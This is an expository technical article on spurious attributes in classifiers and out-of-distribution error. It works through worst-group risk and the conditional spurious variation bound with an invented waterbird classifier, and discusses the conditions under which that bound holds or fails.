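# Spurious Attribute Dependence and Out-of-Distribution Error in Classifiers

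## Classifiers, spurious attributes and changed correlations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from examples that developers have labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't distinguish the features that make an answer right from those that merely accompany it. If most photographs of waterbirds in the collection show water behind the bird, the classifier may come to depend on the water. It will then do well on new photographs gathered in the same way, but badly on photographs of waterbirds away from water, such as a duck standing in a wood.

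Researchers call a property such as the background a spurious attribute. Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The link between tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, since the moon drives both. Yet the link is stable, so a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do fairly well. Machine-learning researchers tend to judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it carries over to new data. Bell and Wang recall a pneumonia detector, trained on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, that had learned to use a metal token which technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals place the token slightly differently, so its position helps predict disease even though it has nothing to do with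 the lungs.

For studying error on new data, it is enough to define a spurious attribute as a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it.

### Labels, groups and risk

In the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, the photograph is the input, X. The correct answer, waterbird or landbird, is the label, Y. The background, land or water, is the attribute, Z. All examples with the same label form a class. All examples with the same label and the same attribute value form a group, so this task has four groups, such as waterbirds on land.

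A loss function gives each answer a number, higher for worse answers. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks usually train on a smoother version, cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the model gives to the correct class falls. The risk of a model f on a distribution P is its expected loss there:

R(P, f) = E_P[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

With the simple loss, risk is the error rate. Empirical risk is the average loss over a finite sample. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), searches for the model with the lowest empirical risk on the training set.

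A large network can fit its training set almost perfectly, so its training error is a poor estimate of its risk. Developers therefore hold out some labelled examples from the same distribution and test the model on those. The error on these examples is a fair estimate of risk on the training distribution. But the held-out examples contain the same correlation between bird and background as the training set, so a good score on them is no evidence that the model ignores the background.

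One remedy is to consider each group's risk separately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the worst-group risk, which is the highest expected loss in any single group. They aim to do well on every test distribution that mixes the groups in some proportion. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, and the worst possible mixture consists of the worst group alone. Their training method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the worst-group risk on the training data.

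### An example with four error rates

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that 95% of each class has its usual background. A hypothetical classifier has the following error rates in the four groups.

| Group | Share in training | Share if background is independent of class | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 47.5% | 25% | 0.01 |
| Landbirds on water | 2.5% | 25% | 0.21 |
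| Waterbirds on water | 47.5% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.5% | 25% | 0.45 |

On the training distribution, the error among landbirds is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.02. Among waterbirds it is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.07. The classes are equally common, so the overall error is the mean of these two errors, 0.045.

If the background is instead independent of the class, with half of each class on land and half on water, the error is 0.11 among landbirds, 0.25 among waterbirds and 0.18 overall. The overall error has quadrupled, although the model and the distribution of photographs within each group are unchanged. The worst-group risk is 0.45 in both cases because it does not depend on how common the groups are.

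A developer with 1,000 held-out photographs would see about 45 mistakes and report an accuracy of 95.5%. That figure would not show that 16 or 17 of the mistakes came from the only about 50 photographs with a bird on its unusual background.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is common. It is not obvious why ordinary training should produce it, since a model could use the bird's shape alone if the shape determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested this on a deliberately easy task. They divided images of handwritten digits into two classes that a linear boundary could separate using the digit alone, and added a two-valued feature to represent background colour. They varied how often the colour agreed with the class in training, then reversed the relation at test time. The stronger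 the training correlation, the worse the linear classifier did on the reversed data. They attribute the failure to two kinds of skew that the correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical.

Collecting more data from the same distribution does not stop a classifier from failing when a spurious correlation changes. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, construct a case in which the model with the lowest possible risk on the training distribution is nearly perfect there but fails once the correlation changes. In a small simulation along these lines, the label and attribute each took the values 1 and −1 and had a correlation of 0.99 in training. A linear model trained in the ordinary way scored 88.5% on test data where the label and attribute were unrelated, and 27.2% where their correlation was −0.99.

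### What can change between training and test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) risk is the risk on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Distributions can differ in many ways, and a result about one kind of difference may not hold for another.

In a correlation shift, only the frequency of each attribute value within each class changes. Yi and colleagues define it by two conditions on the test distribution Q:

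Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z)

The classes stay as common as they were, and the photographs within each group keep the same distribution. If r(y, z) is the risk in the group with label y and attribute z, the risk under any such Q is

R(Q, f) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z Q(z | y) r(y, z)

In this expression, only Q(z | y) can differ from training. Both calculations with the invented classifier apply the expression.

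Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. If waterbirds rose from half of all photographs to four-fifths, with the backgrounds in each class as in training, the invented classifier's error would rise from 0.045 to 0.06 because it misclassifies waterbirds more often than the other class. An observed drop in performance can come from both label shift and changed correlations. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, tests on topics absent from training and works out how much of the collapse in performance comes from changed class frequencies and how much from a lost ability to tell the classes apart.

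Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. A correlation shift can also be a covariate shift. If every photograph shows the bird clearly enough to determine the label, moving birds to other backgrounds changes which photographs are common but not their correct labels. When a bird is too blurred to identify, however, a lake in the background is evidence that it is a waterbird, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often waterbirds are found on water. A change in that frequency changes the probability of the label given the photograph, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift.

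Finally, test data can contain kinds of input that training never covered. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this diversity shift. They consider the features that do not cause the label and divide them according to whether a feature value occurs in both distributions or in only one. Values that occur in only one contribute to diversity shift. Values that occur in both, but with a different relation to the label, contribute to correlation shift, which they measure as

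½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y | p(y | z) − q(y | z) | dz

where p and q describe training and test. The measure lies between 0 and 1. For the invented example, with a sum over two backgrounds in place of the integral, the change from 95% usual backgrounds to independence gives 0.45, and the diversity shift is zero. This number describes the data alone and would be the same for a classifier that ignored backgrounds completely.

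Ye and colleagues found that most of the data sets they examined are dominated by one kind of shift, and that most of the specialized training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one kind. They also estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the ImageNet photograph collection and a later version, ImageNet-V2, even though the two collections look alike.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets with realistic shifts, makes much the same division in different terms. It uses "subpopulation shift" when every test group was present in training but in a different proportion, and "domain generalization" when the test domains are new. An example of domain generalization is a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also uses.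 Training data can help to answer questions about correlation shift only if there is overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute that can occur at test time also occurs in training. If the training set had contained no waterbirds on land, the last error rate in the table would be unknown, and it could not be obtained by reweighting the other three.

### High averages and the four standard test sets

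Most experiments on spurious attributes use some or all of four data sets.

| Data set | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird in a photograph | Land or water background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair in a celebrity's photograph | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
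| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 (toxic, no identity mentioned), with four groups |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so the change from training to test is close to a pure correlation shift. The other three test sets roughly keep the training correlation, so the dependence shows up on them only when researchers report results for each group separately.

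A classifier can depend heavily on an attribute and still have high average accuracy, because the groups for which the attribute is misleading are small. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on data with that composition. Sagawa and colleagues found the following test results for ordinary training, with the Waterbirds average weighted by the group proportions in the training set.

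| Data set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even in the worst group. The differences between groups appeared only on data the models had not been trained on.

However, a low worst-group score does not prove that the model relies on the attribute. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues report 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, but they warn that part of the gap may exist because some groups are harder to classify. For example, annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity.

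The strength of the correlation also varies across the four data sets. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, compared with 52% of the dark-haired people. In MultiNLI, according to counts by Yi and colleagues, negation words occur in 16% of contradictions and only 2 to 3% of the other pairs, so most contradictions lack this clue. In CivilComments, 58% of toxic comments and 38% of non-toxic ones mention an identity. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sort data sets by the kinds of imbalance they contain, and of these four they count only Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation. They classify MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, meaning that one attribute value is much rarer than another. The two text data sets are therefore weaker tests of what happens when a correlation changes.

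Worst-group figures for CivilComments from the following three papers are not comparable, because researchers divide the dataset differently. Yi and colleagues use four groups, according to whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. Koh and colleagues cross each identity with the label, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. Yang and colleagues use a version with 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003.

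Even so, the four are still in regular use. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) reports average and worst-group accuracy on each, and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) tests vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the particular task, on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Two questions

The developer of the invented classifier needs to measure how much it depends on the background and to learn how that dependence relates to error on new data. The worst-group risk of 0.45 does not isolate this dependence, since it would also be high for a classifier that ignored backgrounds and was bad at recognizing waterbirds anywhere. Comparing performance across backgrounds within a class avoids that confusion, and conditional spurious variation (CSV), the measure that Yi and colleagues propose, is built on such comparisons. The developer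 has measured an error of 0.045 on held-out data but does not know which backgrounds future photographs will have. A useful measure would therefore bound how far the error can rise above 0.045 under any mixture of backgrounds.

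## The loss gap within a class and the bound it gives

The range of possible test distributions determines how far the invented bird classifier's error can rise above 0.045. Yi and colleagues allow every distribution that meets the two conditions for a correlation shift. This lets P(Z | Y), the frequency of each attribute value within a class, change freely while everything else stays fixed.

For the bird classifier, this means that only the share of landbirds on water and the share of waterbirds on land can vary. Both are 0.05 in training, and each can independently take any value from 0 to 1 at test time. The possible test distributions therefore include one in which no bird has its usual background and another in which all birds are on land.

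Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, had already studied nearly the same family. They require every attribute value to have a positive probability in every class. This excludes the distribution in which no bird has its usual background but allows distributions arbitrarily close to it, so the upper limit on the risk is the same. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, start from a causal model in which the label and the attribute both affect the input, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. They also assume that the label affects the input only through features that some function of the input can recover. Yi and colleagues need neither assumption, because their bound follows from the two conditions alone.

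A researcher who knows the attribute of each test example can construct members of the family by changing how many examples to draw from each group. Makar and D'Amour did this with 21,232 chest X-ray studies. In their training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They built six test distributions in which this figure ranged from 10% to 95%, and kept the overall frequency of pneumonia constant. An ordinary neural network did better than the other methods they compared when the figure was 90%, as in training, but its performance fell quickly as the association weakened or reversed. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) similarly changes the mixture of four groups while keeping the distribution of features within each group the same.

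### Conditional spurious variation

Yi and colleagues define the conditional spurious variation of a model f as

CSV(f) = E_Y [ sup over z₁, z₂ of ( E[loss(f(X), Y) | Y, Z = z₁] − E[loss(f(X), Y) | Y, Z = z₂] ) ]

Inside the formula, E[loss(f(X), Y) | Y, Z = z₁] is the expected loss in one group, such as waterbirds on land. The formula subtracts the expected loss in another group of the same class, such as waterbirds on water. With finitely many attribute values, the supremum ("sup") is the maximum, so it selects the pair of values with the largest difference. Since the pair can come in either order, the result is never negative. E_Y then averages these largest differences over the classes, weighting each class by its frequency.

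With r(y, z) for the risk in a group, as before, the definition becomes

CSV(f) = Σ_y P(y) [ max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z) ]

The invented classifier misclassifies 0.21 of landbirds on water and 0.01 of landbirds on land, a gap of 0.20. For waterbirds the gap is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The classes are equally common, so CSV is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30.

Real classifiers can have gaps of this size. One of the models that Yi and colleagues tested on Waterbirds was trained in the ordinary way, except that they sampled the two classes equally often. It correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 76.7% of those on water, and 94.9% of waterbirds on water but only 68.8% of those on land. The gaps in error rate are 0.226 for landbirds and 0.261 for waterbirds, so on these test figures CSV lies between the two, depending on how common each class is.

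CSV compares backgrounds within a class because a correlation shift changes neither the group risks r(y, z) nor the class frequencies. CSV therefore has the same value for every distribution in the family, and in principle a developer can compute it from the training distribution without test data.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, also hold P(X | Y, Z) fixed, with a demographic attribute as Z, but they let the frequency of the label change within each demographic group. They prove that error rates conditioned on both label and attribute stay exactly the same. The share of a demographic group that receives a positive decision does not, because it depends on how many members have the positive label. Under this shift, the gaps within each class would stay the same, but CSV could still change because the class frequencies that weight the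 gaps may change.

### From the gap to the bound

The bound takes only a few lines to prove. The risk on any distribution Q in the family is a weighted average of the group risks, and the training risk differs from it only in having P(z | y) in place of Q(z | y). Subtracting one from the other gives

R(Q, f) − R(P, f) = Σ_y P(y) [ Σ_z Q(z | y) r(y, z) − Σ_z P(z | y) r(y, z) ]

Inside the brackets are two weighted averages of the same numbers, the group risks in class y. A weighted average cannot be higher than the largest of its numbers or lower than the smallest. The two averages therefore differ by at most max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z), which is the gap for class y. Averaging over the classes gives

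| R(Q, f) − R(P, f) | ≤ CSV(f)

A developer never sees R(P, f) itself, only an average loss over a finite sample, R_emp(P, f). The distance from this average to R(Q, f) is at most its distance to R(P, f) plus the distance from R(P, f) to R(Q, f). This is the triangle inequality, and it yields Theorem 2 of Yi and colleagues:

| R_emp(P, f) − R(Q, f) | ≤ | R_emp(P, f) − R(P, f) | + CSV(f)

for every Q in the family. The term | R_emp(P, f) − R(P, f) | is the ordinary generalization error, which exists even if the test data come from the training distribution. Learning theory has many ways to bound it. CSV covers whatever the change in correlation adds.

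For the invented classifier, the bound on the test error is 0.045 + 0.30 = 0.345. This treats 0.045 as the exact risk on the training distribution. If it were estimated from 1,000 held-out photographs, its standard error would be about 0.007, and the bound would have to be slightly larger to allow for that error. A developer could also start from the empirical risk on the training set. If the classifier made no mistakes there, the empirical risk would be 0, the generalization error 0.045, and the bound again 0.345.

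CSV in this theorem is a difference between expected losses, not between average losses on the training examples. For a large network, the gap on the training examples may be almost zero. Estimating the true gap from a sample is a separate problem.

### The exact worst case

The same decomposition gives the highest risk in the family exactly. Q(z | y) can change freely and separately in each class, so the worst distribution places every example of a class on the attribute value where that class has its highest loss:

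max over Q of R(Q, f) = Σ_y P(y) max_z r(y, z)

For the invented classifier, this means every landbird is on water and every waterbird is on land. The error is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.33, slightly below the bound of 0.345.

To see where the difference of 0.015 comes from, write r̄(y) for the average loss in class y on the training distribution. The training risk plus CSV is

Σ_y P(y) [ r̄(y) + max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z) ]

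and subtracting the exact worst case leaves

Σ_y P(y) [ r̄(y) − min_z r(y, z) ]

The bound is too high by the class-weighted mean of the difference between the average and minimum loss within each class. This difference is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 for landbirds and 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 for waterbirds, and their mean is 0.015.

The excess is small in this example because 95% of each class already has the background on which the classifier does best, as is usually the case when a model has learned to exploit a common association. If the same classifier, with the same four error rates, started on a distribution where only 5% of each class had its usual background, its error would be 0.315 and the bound would be 0.615. The exact worst case would still be 0.33. The error could rise by only 0.015 because most birds would already be on the background where the classifier does worse. The bound is so loose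 here because it limits changes in both directions, and the error could fall to 0.03 if all the birds moved to their usual backgrounds.

CSV equals the difference between the highest and lowest risks in the family. The lowest risk is the class-weighted sum of the smallest group losses. For the invented classifier, the lowest risk is 0.03 and the highest is 0.33, so CSV is 0.30. The training risk lies within this range, so the largest possible change from it is at least half of CSV and at most all of it.

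A developer who can limit how far the backgrounds will shift can get a tighter bound. Let D(y) be half the sum, over attribute values, of the absolute changes in their frequency within class y. This is the share of the class that has to move from one attribute value to another. Moving an example changes its expected loss by at most the gap for its class, so

| R(Q, f) − R(P, f) | ≤ Σ_y P(y) D(y) [ max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z) ]

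If the share of birds with their usual background falls from 95% to 50%, D(y) is 0.45 in both classes and the limit is 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135, which is exactly how much the error rises, from 0.045 to 0.18. In the worst case, every bird is on the bad background. D(y) is then 0.95, because 5% of the birds were already there, and the limit is 0.285. Adding this to 0.045 gives the exact error of 0.33. CSV by itself is the limit when the entire class moves from one background to the other.

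These figures are all below the worst-group risk of 0.45, which is the worst case when the class frequencies can also change. In the family of Yi and colleagues, half of the photographs must still show landbirds, and the classifier gets at most 21% of those wrong.

The exact formula and CSV both need the group losses, so the exact formula is the better choice for someone who wants only the worst case. CSV is useful for splitting that worst case into the error the model already makes and the error that a changed correlation could add. Yi and colleagues penalize these two errors separately in training.

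### Separation and constant risk

CSV is zero if the model's output gives no further information about the attribute once the label is known. This condition is called separation and is written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. For the bird classifier, it would mean that waterbirds on land have the same distribution of scores as waterbirds on water, and likewise for landbirds. Theorem 1 of Yi and colleagues shows that such a model has the same risk on every distribution in the family.

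For the proof, take any set B of possible outputs. On a test distribution Q, the probability that the output for an example of class y falls in B is

Q(f(X) ∈ B | y) = Σ_z Q(z | y) P(f(X) ∈ B | y, z)

Under separation, P(f(X) ∈ B | y, z) does not depend on z, so it factors out of the sum over z. The remaining weights add up to 1, which leaves P(f(X) ∈ B | y), the same as in training. The class frequencies are also unchanged, so the joint distribution of outputs and labels is the same in training and test. The risk depends only on that joint distribution, so it doesn't change either.

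Makar and D'Amour prove more directly that the risk is constant. If the output is independent of the attribute within a class, so is the loss. All groups in a class then have the same risk, so the class's risk does not depend on how Q weights them.

The longer argument also shows, as the theorem states, that the distribution of the label given the output stays the same. If 80% of the training photographs with a score of 0.8 show waterbirds, 80% of the test photographs with that score will too. Other measures that depend only on outputs and labels also stay constant, including the area under the ROC curve, which Makar and D'Amour used in their X-ray tests. This area is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is not an average of group losses, so the bound from CSV does not apply to it directly.

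Separation usually lowers accuracy on data like the training set. Makar and D'Amour note that the best possible predictor for the training distribution does not in general satisfy separation, since the attribute helps to predict the label there. They also prove that, under their causal assumptions, the best predictor among those with constant risk does satisfy it. The loss of accuracy therefore appears only in comparison with predictors whose performance depends on the correlation.

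### Zero CSV without separation

*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) introduced the term "risk invariant" for a predictor that has the same risk on every distribution in a family of this kind. Since CSV is the width of the range of risks, a predictor is risk invariant exactly when its CSV is zero. Separation is a stronger condition, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It requires equal distributions of outputs within each class, while zero CSV requires only equal mean losses, and different output distributions can have the same mean loss.

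Suppose a model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for being a waterbird. Every waterbird on water gets 0.8, while half of the waterbirds on land get 0.6 and the other half get 1.0. Landbirds get the same distribution of scores on both backgrounds, so only the waterbirds can contribute to CSV. The model violates separation, because a waterbird's score reveals its background. Whether CSV detects this violation depends on the loss.

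| Loss for a waterbird | Mean on water | Mean on land | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the score is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minus the score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.223 | 0.255 | 0.032 |
| 1 if the score is below 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer who labels a photograph a waterbird at any score of 0.5 or more would correctly find a CSV of zero for that rule. If the developer later raised the threshold to 0.7 to avoid false alarms, the classifier would miss half of the waterbirds on land, and CSV would be 0.25 if the classes were equally common. The meaning of a score can also change while the risk stays constant. If all waterbirds moved to land, none would score 0.8, so any photograph with that score would show a landbird.

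Separation is equivalent to zero CSV for every bounded loss, because whenever two output distributions differ, some bounded loss has a different mean under each. A single loss is enough in the common case where the output is a final decision between two classes and the loss counts errors. The error rate in a group then determines how often the model gives each answer, so equal error rates imply separation. With three classes, equal error rates don't imply separation. A model might mistake 10% of contradictions with negation words for neutral pairs and 10% of the other contradictions for entailments. The error rates would match, but the outputs would still depend on the negation words.

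### The information-theoretic bound

Theorem 2 leaves open whether making a model ignore the attribute could worsen the other term in the bound, the ordinary generalization error. Yi and colleagues address this in Theorem 3. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A well-known kind of bound says that a model generalizes well if it carries little information about the particular examples in its training set. Theorem 3 gives a bound of this kind for a learned model f that is independent of the attributes in the training set once the labels are known:

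E_gen ≤ inf_g √( (M² / 4n) [ I(S_{x−g(z)}, S_y; f | S_y, S_{g(z)}) + I(S_y; f) ] )

E_gen is the absolute difference between the expected loss on the training set and the risk, n is the number of training examples, and M is the largest possible loss. S_y contains the training labels. Subtracting g(z), a function of the attribute value z, from each input x gives S_{x−g(z)}, and "inf" means the lowest bound over all choices of g.

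Yi and colleagues present this as an improvement on the classical bound and conclude that ignoring the attribute does not conflict with ordinary generalization, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. A lemma in their proof shows that subtracting g(z) can never lower the information term below its value for a constant g, which removes nothing from the input. With a constant g, the expression reduces to the information that the model carries about the whole training set, as in the classical bound. The only remaining gain comes from counting information in the learned function rather than in its parameters, and this is available to any model. The factor in the bound also needs correcting, since the last step of the proof gives M²/2n instead of M²/4n.

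The condition in Theorem 3 also differs from separation, because it concerns how the learned model depends on the attributes of the training examples, whereas separation concerns how the model's output depends on the attribute of a new input. For example, a program that someone wrote before collecting any data might answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It carries no information about the training set, so it meets the condition and has an expected generalization error of zero. Yet its output depends only on the background, and its CSV is 1. Theorem 3 shows that models which meet its condition have a guarantee no worse than the usual one, but we can conclude little from it about models with a small CSV.

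### What the number leaves out

A classifier can have a low CSV and still perform poorly. One that guesses by tossing a coin has an error rate of 0.5 in every group, so its CSV is zero. One that labels every bird a landbird also has a CSV of zero, because it is always right in one class and always wrong in the other, and CSV only compares groups within a class. The bound holds for both classifiers, but it gives a test error of 0.5, all of which comes from the training risk.

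A high CSV, like a low worst-group score, may occur because some groups are harder to classify, for instance if grass hides the feet of waterbirds on land. The error would still rise if more waterbirds appeared on land, so the bound would hold even though the model had learned no shortcut.

The value of CSV also depends on the loss. It lies between 0 and 1 when the loss counts errors. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes in one group can make the gap very large. Yi and colleagues assume a loss between 0 and M, which ordinary cross-entropy satisfies only if the predicted probabilities stay above some fixed positive value. Two models that make identical decisions can also have different CSVs under cross-entropy if one is more confident. A CSV computed from cross-entropy therefore bounds the change in cross-entropy and cannot be read as a change in accuracy.

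Finally, a rare attribute value counts as much as a common one. Suppose that one waterbird in a thousand appears on snow and that the invented classifier misses 95% of these birds but does no worse than usual on landbirds on snow. Its error on the training distribution rises by less than 0.001, but the gap for waterbirds grows from 0.40 to 0.90 and CSV rises from 0.30 to 0.55. This happens because the chosen family includes a distribution with every waterbird on snow. If a developer has good reason to think that snow will stay rare, it makes more sense to weight the group risks by a range of plausible background frequencies and find the highest resulting error.

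## When the bound holds and when it fails

The bound of 0.345 for the invented classifier covers every mixture of backgrounds within the two classes, but it depends on three conditions. Within each group, test photographs must have the same distribution as training photographs. Waterbirds and landbirds must stay as common as they were in training. The training data must also have overlap, meaning that it includes every group found in the test data. Given these conditions, the bound follows by arithmetic. A fourth condition, on the process that produces the data, is that the link between label and attribute can change without changing anything else. Whether this is possible depends on which variables cause which.

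### New inputs within a group

A coarse attribute can easily violate the requirement that inputs have the same distribution given the label and the attribute. Suppose every land background in the training set is a forest, but the test photographs include beaches. The developer records both as "land", but waterbirds on land look different in the test set, so the measured error rate of 0.45 may not apply to them. Makar and D'Amour cite classifiers that were trained mostly on cows on grass and then misclassified cows on beaches.

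The mix of birds within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests training methods on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species within the minority group. Most of the methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is vulnerable to this change because it assumes that each group's training distribution still holds at test time, and the smallest groups are only about 1% of the data. The paper proposes training against a range of distributions within each group as well as a range of group mixtures.

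A similar allowance repairs the bound. Suppose that at most a share τ of the test examples in each group are of a new kind and that the rest are as in training. If the loss cannot exceed M, then

R(Q, f) ≤ (1 − τ) Σ_y P(y) max_z r(y, z) + τM

With τ = 0.1, the invented classifier's error is at most 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.397. The training data contain no information about τ, so the developer needs an outside reason to believe that τ is no more than 0.1.

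The condition can also fail because of a second attribute that nobody recorded. Write W for the weather. The distribution of photographs in a group is a mixture over weather conditions:

P(X | y, z) = Σ_w P(w | y, z) P(X | y, z, w)

If fog becomes more common, the left side changes even though foggy photographs look the same as before. Suppose half of each group's training photographs show fog and the invented classifier's error rates break down as follows.

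| Group | Clear | Fog | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If every test photograph shows fog and every bird is on its unusual background, the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45, which exceeds the bound of 0.345. The developer can make the bound hold again by treating background and weather as one attribute with four values. The gap is then 0.30 for landbirds and 0.58 for waterbirds, so CSV is 0.44 and the new bound is 0.485. This requires recording the weather in each photograph and measuring twice as many groups.

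Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ran a real test of this kind by adding weather effects to Waterbirds images with probability 0.5 in training and 1.0 at test time. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 66.0% on the original data to 37.0% with the weather effects. Their own method, which uses recorded attributes and knowledge of how each one relates to the label, fell from 84.5% to 70.5%. Accuracy dropped even though they tuned all the methods on validation data that followed the test distribution.

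A variable can break the condition if it is left out of Z. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. If Z is the patient's age group, this difference does not invalidate the bound, because children and adults with the same heart condition form separate groups, each with its own risk. But if Z is the patient's sex and the model moves from a general hospital to a children's hospital, the recordings of female patients with the heart condition will have a new distribution, so a bound based on the gap between the sexes no longer applies.

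### A new environment

Many methods for building classifiers that work in new environments use the environment as the attribute. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays. These methods try to make a model's features independent of the environment within each class. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives a counterexample in which a model achieves this independence and still fails in a new environment.

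Each input in the example has two coordinates, x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α. The label is 1 when the hidden quantity c is at least 0, and α is a constant that differs between environments. Within each class, c is uniform over the range shown.

| Environment | α | c, label 1 | c, label 0 | x₁, label 1 | x₁, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
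| Second training environment | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test environment | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Given the label, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, so any classifier that uses only x₁ satisfies separation. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" makes no training errors. In the test environment, it correctly classifies every example with label 0 but only 25% of those with label 1, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and would give perfect predictions in every environment, but it violates separation because c is distributed differently in the two training environments.

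Yi and colleagues correctly reply that the example does not contradict their theorem, because it violates their requirement of a fixed P(X | Y, Z). The value α = 0 never occurs in training, and no mixture of the two training environments can produce the test data. The rule remains perfect on any such mixture, consistent with the theorem. But the theorem offers little to someone who wants a classifier for a hospital that supplied no training data, since a model can have zero CSV across the old hospitals and any error rate in the new one.

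Mahajan and colleagues prove that matching feature distributions within classes is enough to learn features that generalize if the distribution of c within each class is the same in every environment. They also ran experiments on a data set with a simple but unstable feature and a complicated but stable one. The stable feature had a similar distribution in both training environments, but three methods that matched distributions within classes scored only 55.9% to 64.7% in the test environment, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. A method that was given which examples shared a value of the stable feature scored 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that networks learn the simple feature first and then adjust it to satisfy the constraint. It also matters that the three methods compared environments rather than values of the unstable feature.

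### Changed class frequencies

If the class frequencies can change along with the backgrounds, a distribution can put all its weight on a single group. The invented classifier's exact worst-case risk then rises from 0.33 to 0.45, the worst-group risk, which occurs when every photograph shows a waterbird on land. *ProME* (2026), which proposes a group-robust training method, uses this larger family of distributions.

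Partial knowledge of the class frequencies gives an intermediate result. If a share q of the test photographs show waterbirds, the worst case for the invented classifier is

0.21 (1 − q) + 0.45 q = 0.21 + 0.24 q

This is 0.33 when the classes are equally common and 0.402 when four-fifths of the birds are waterbirds. It exceeds the original bound of 0.345 once waterbirds make up more than about 56% of the photographs, so a modest change in class frequencies can break the guarantee. A developer who knows the new frequencies can use them to recompute the bound. With four-fifths waterbirds, the reweighted training error is 0.06 and the reweighted CSV is 0.36, so the bound becomes 0.42.

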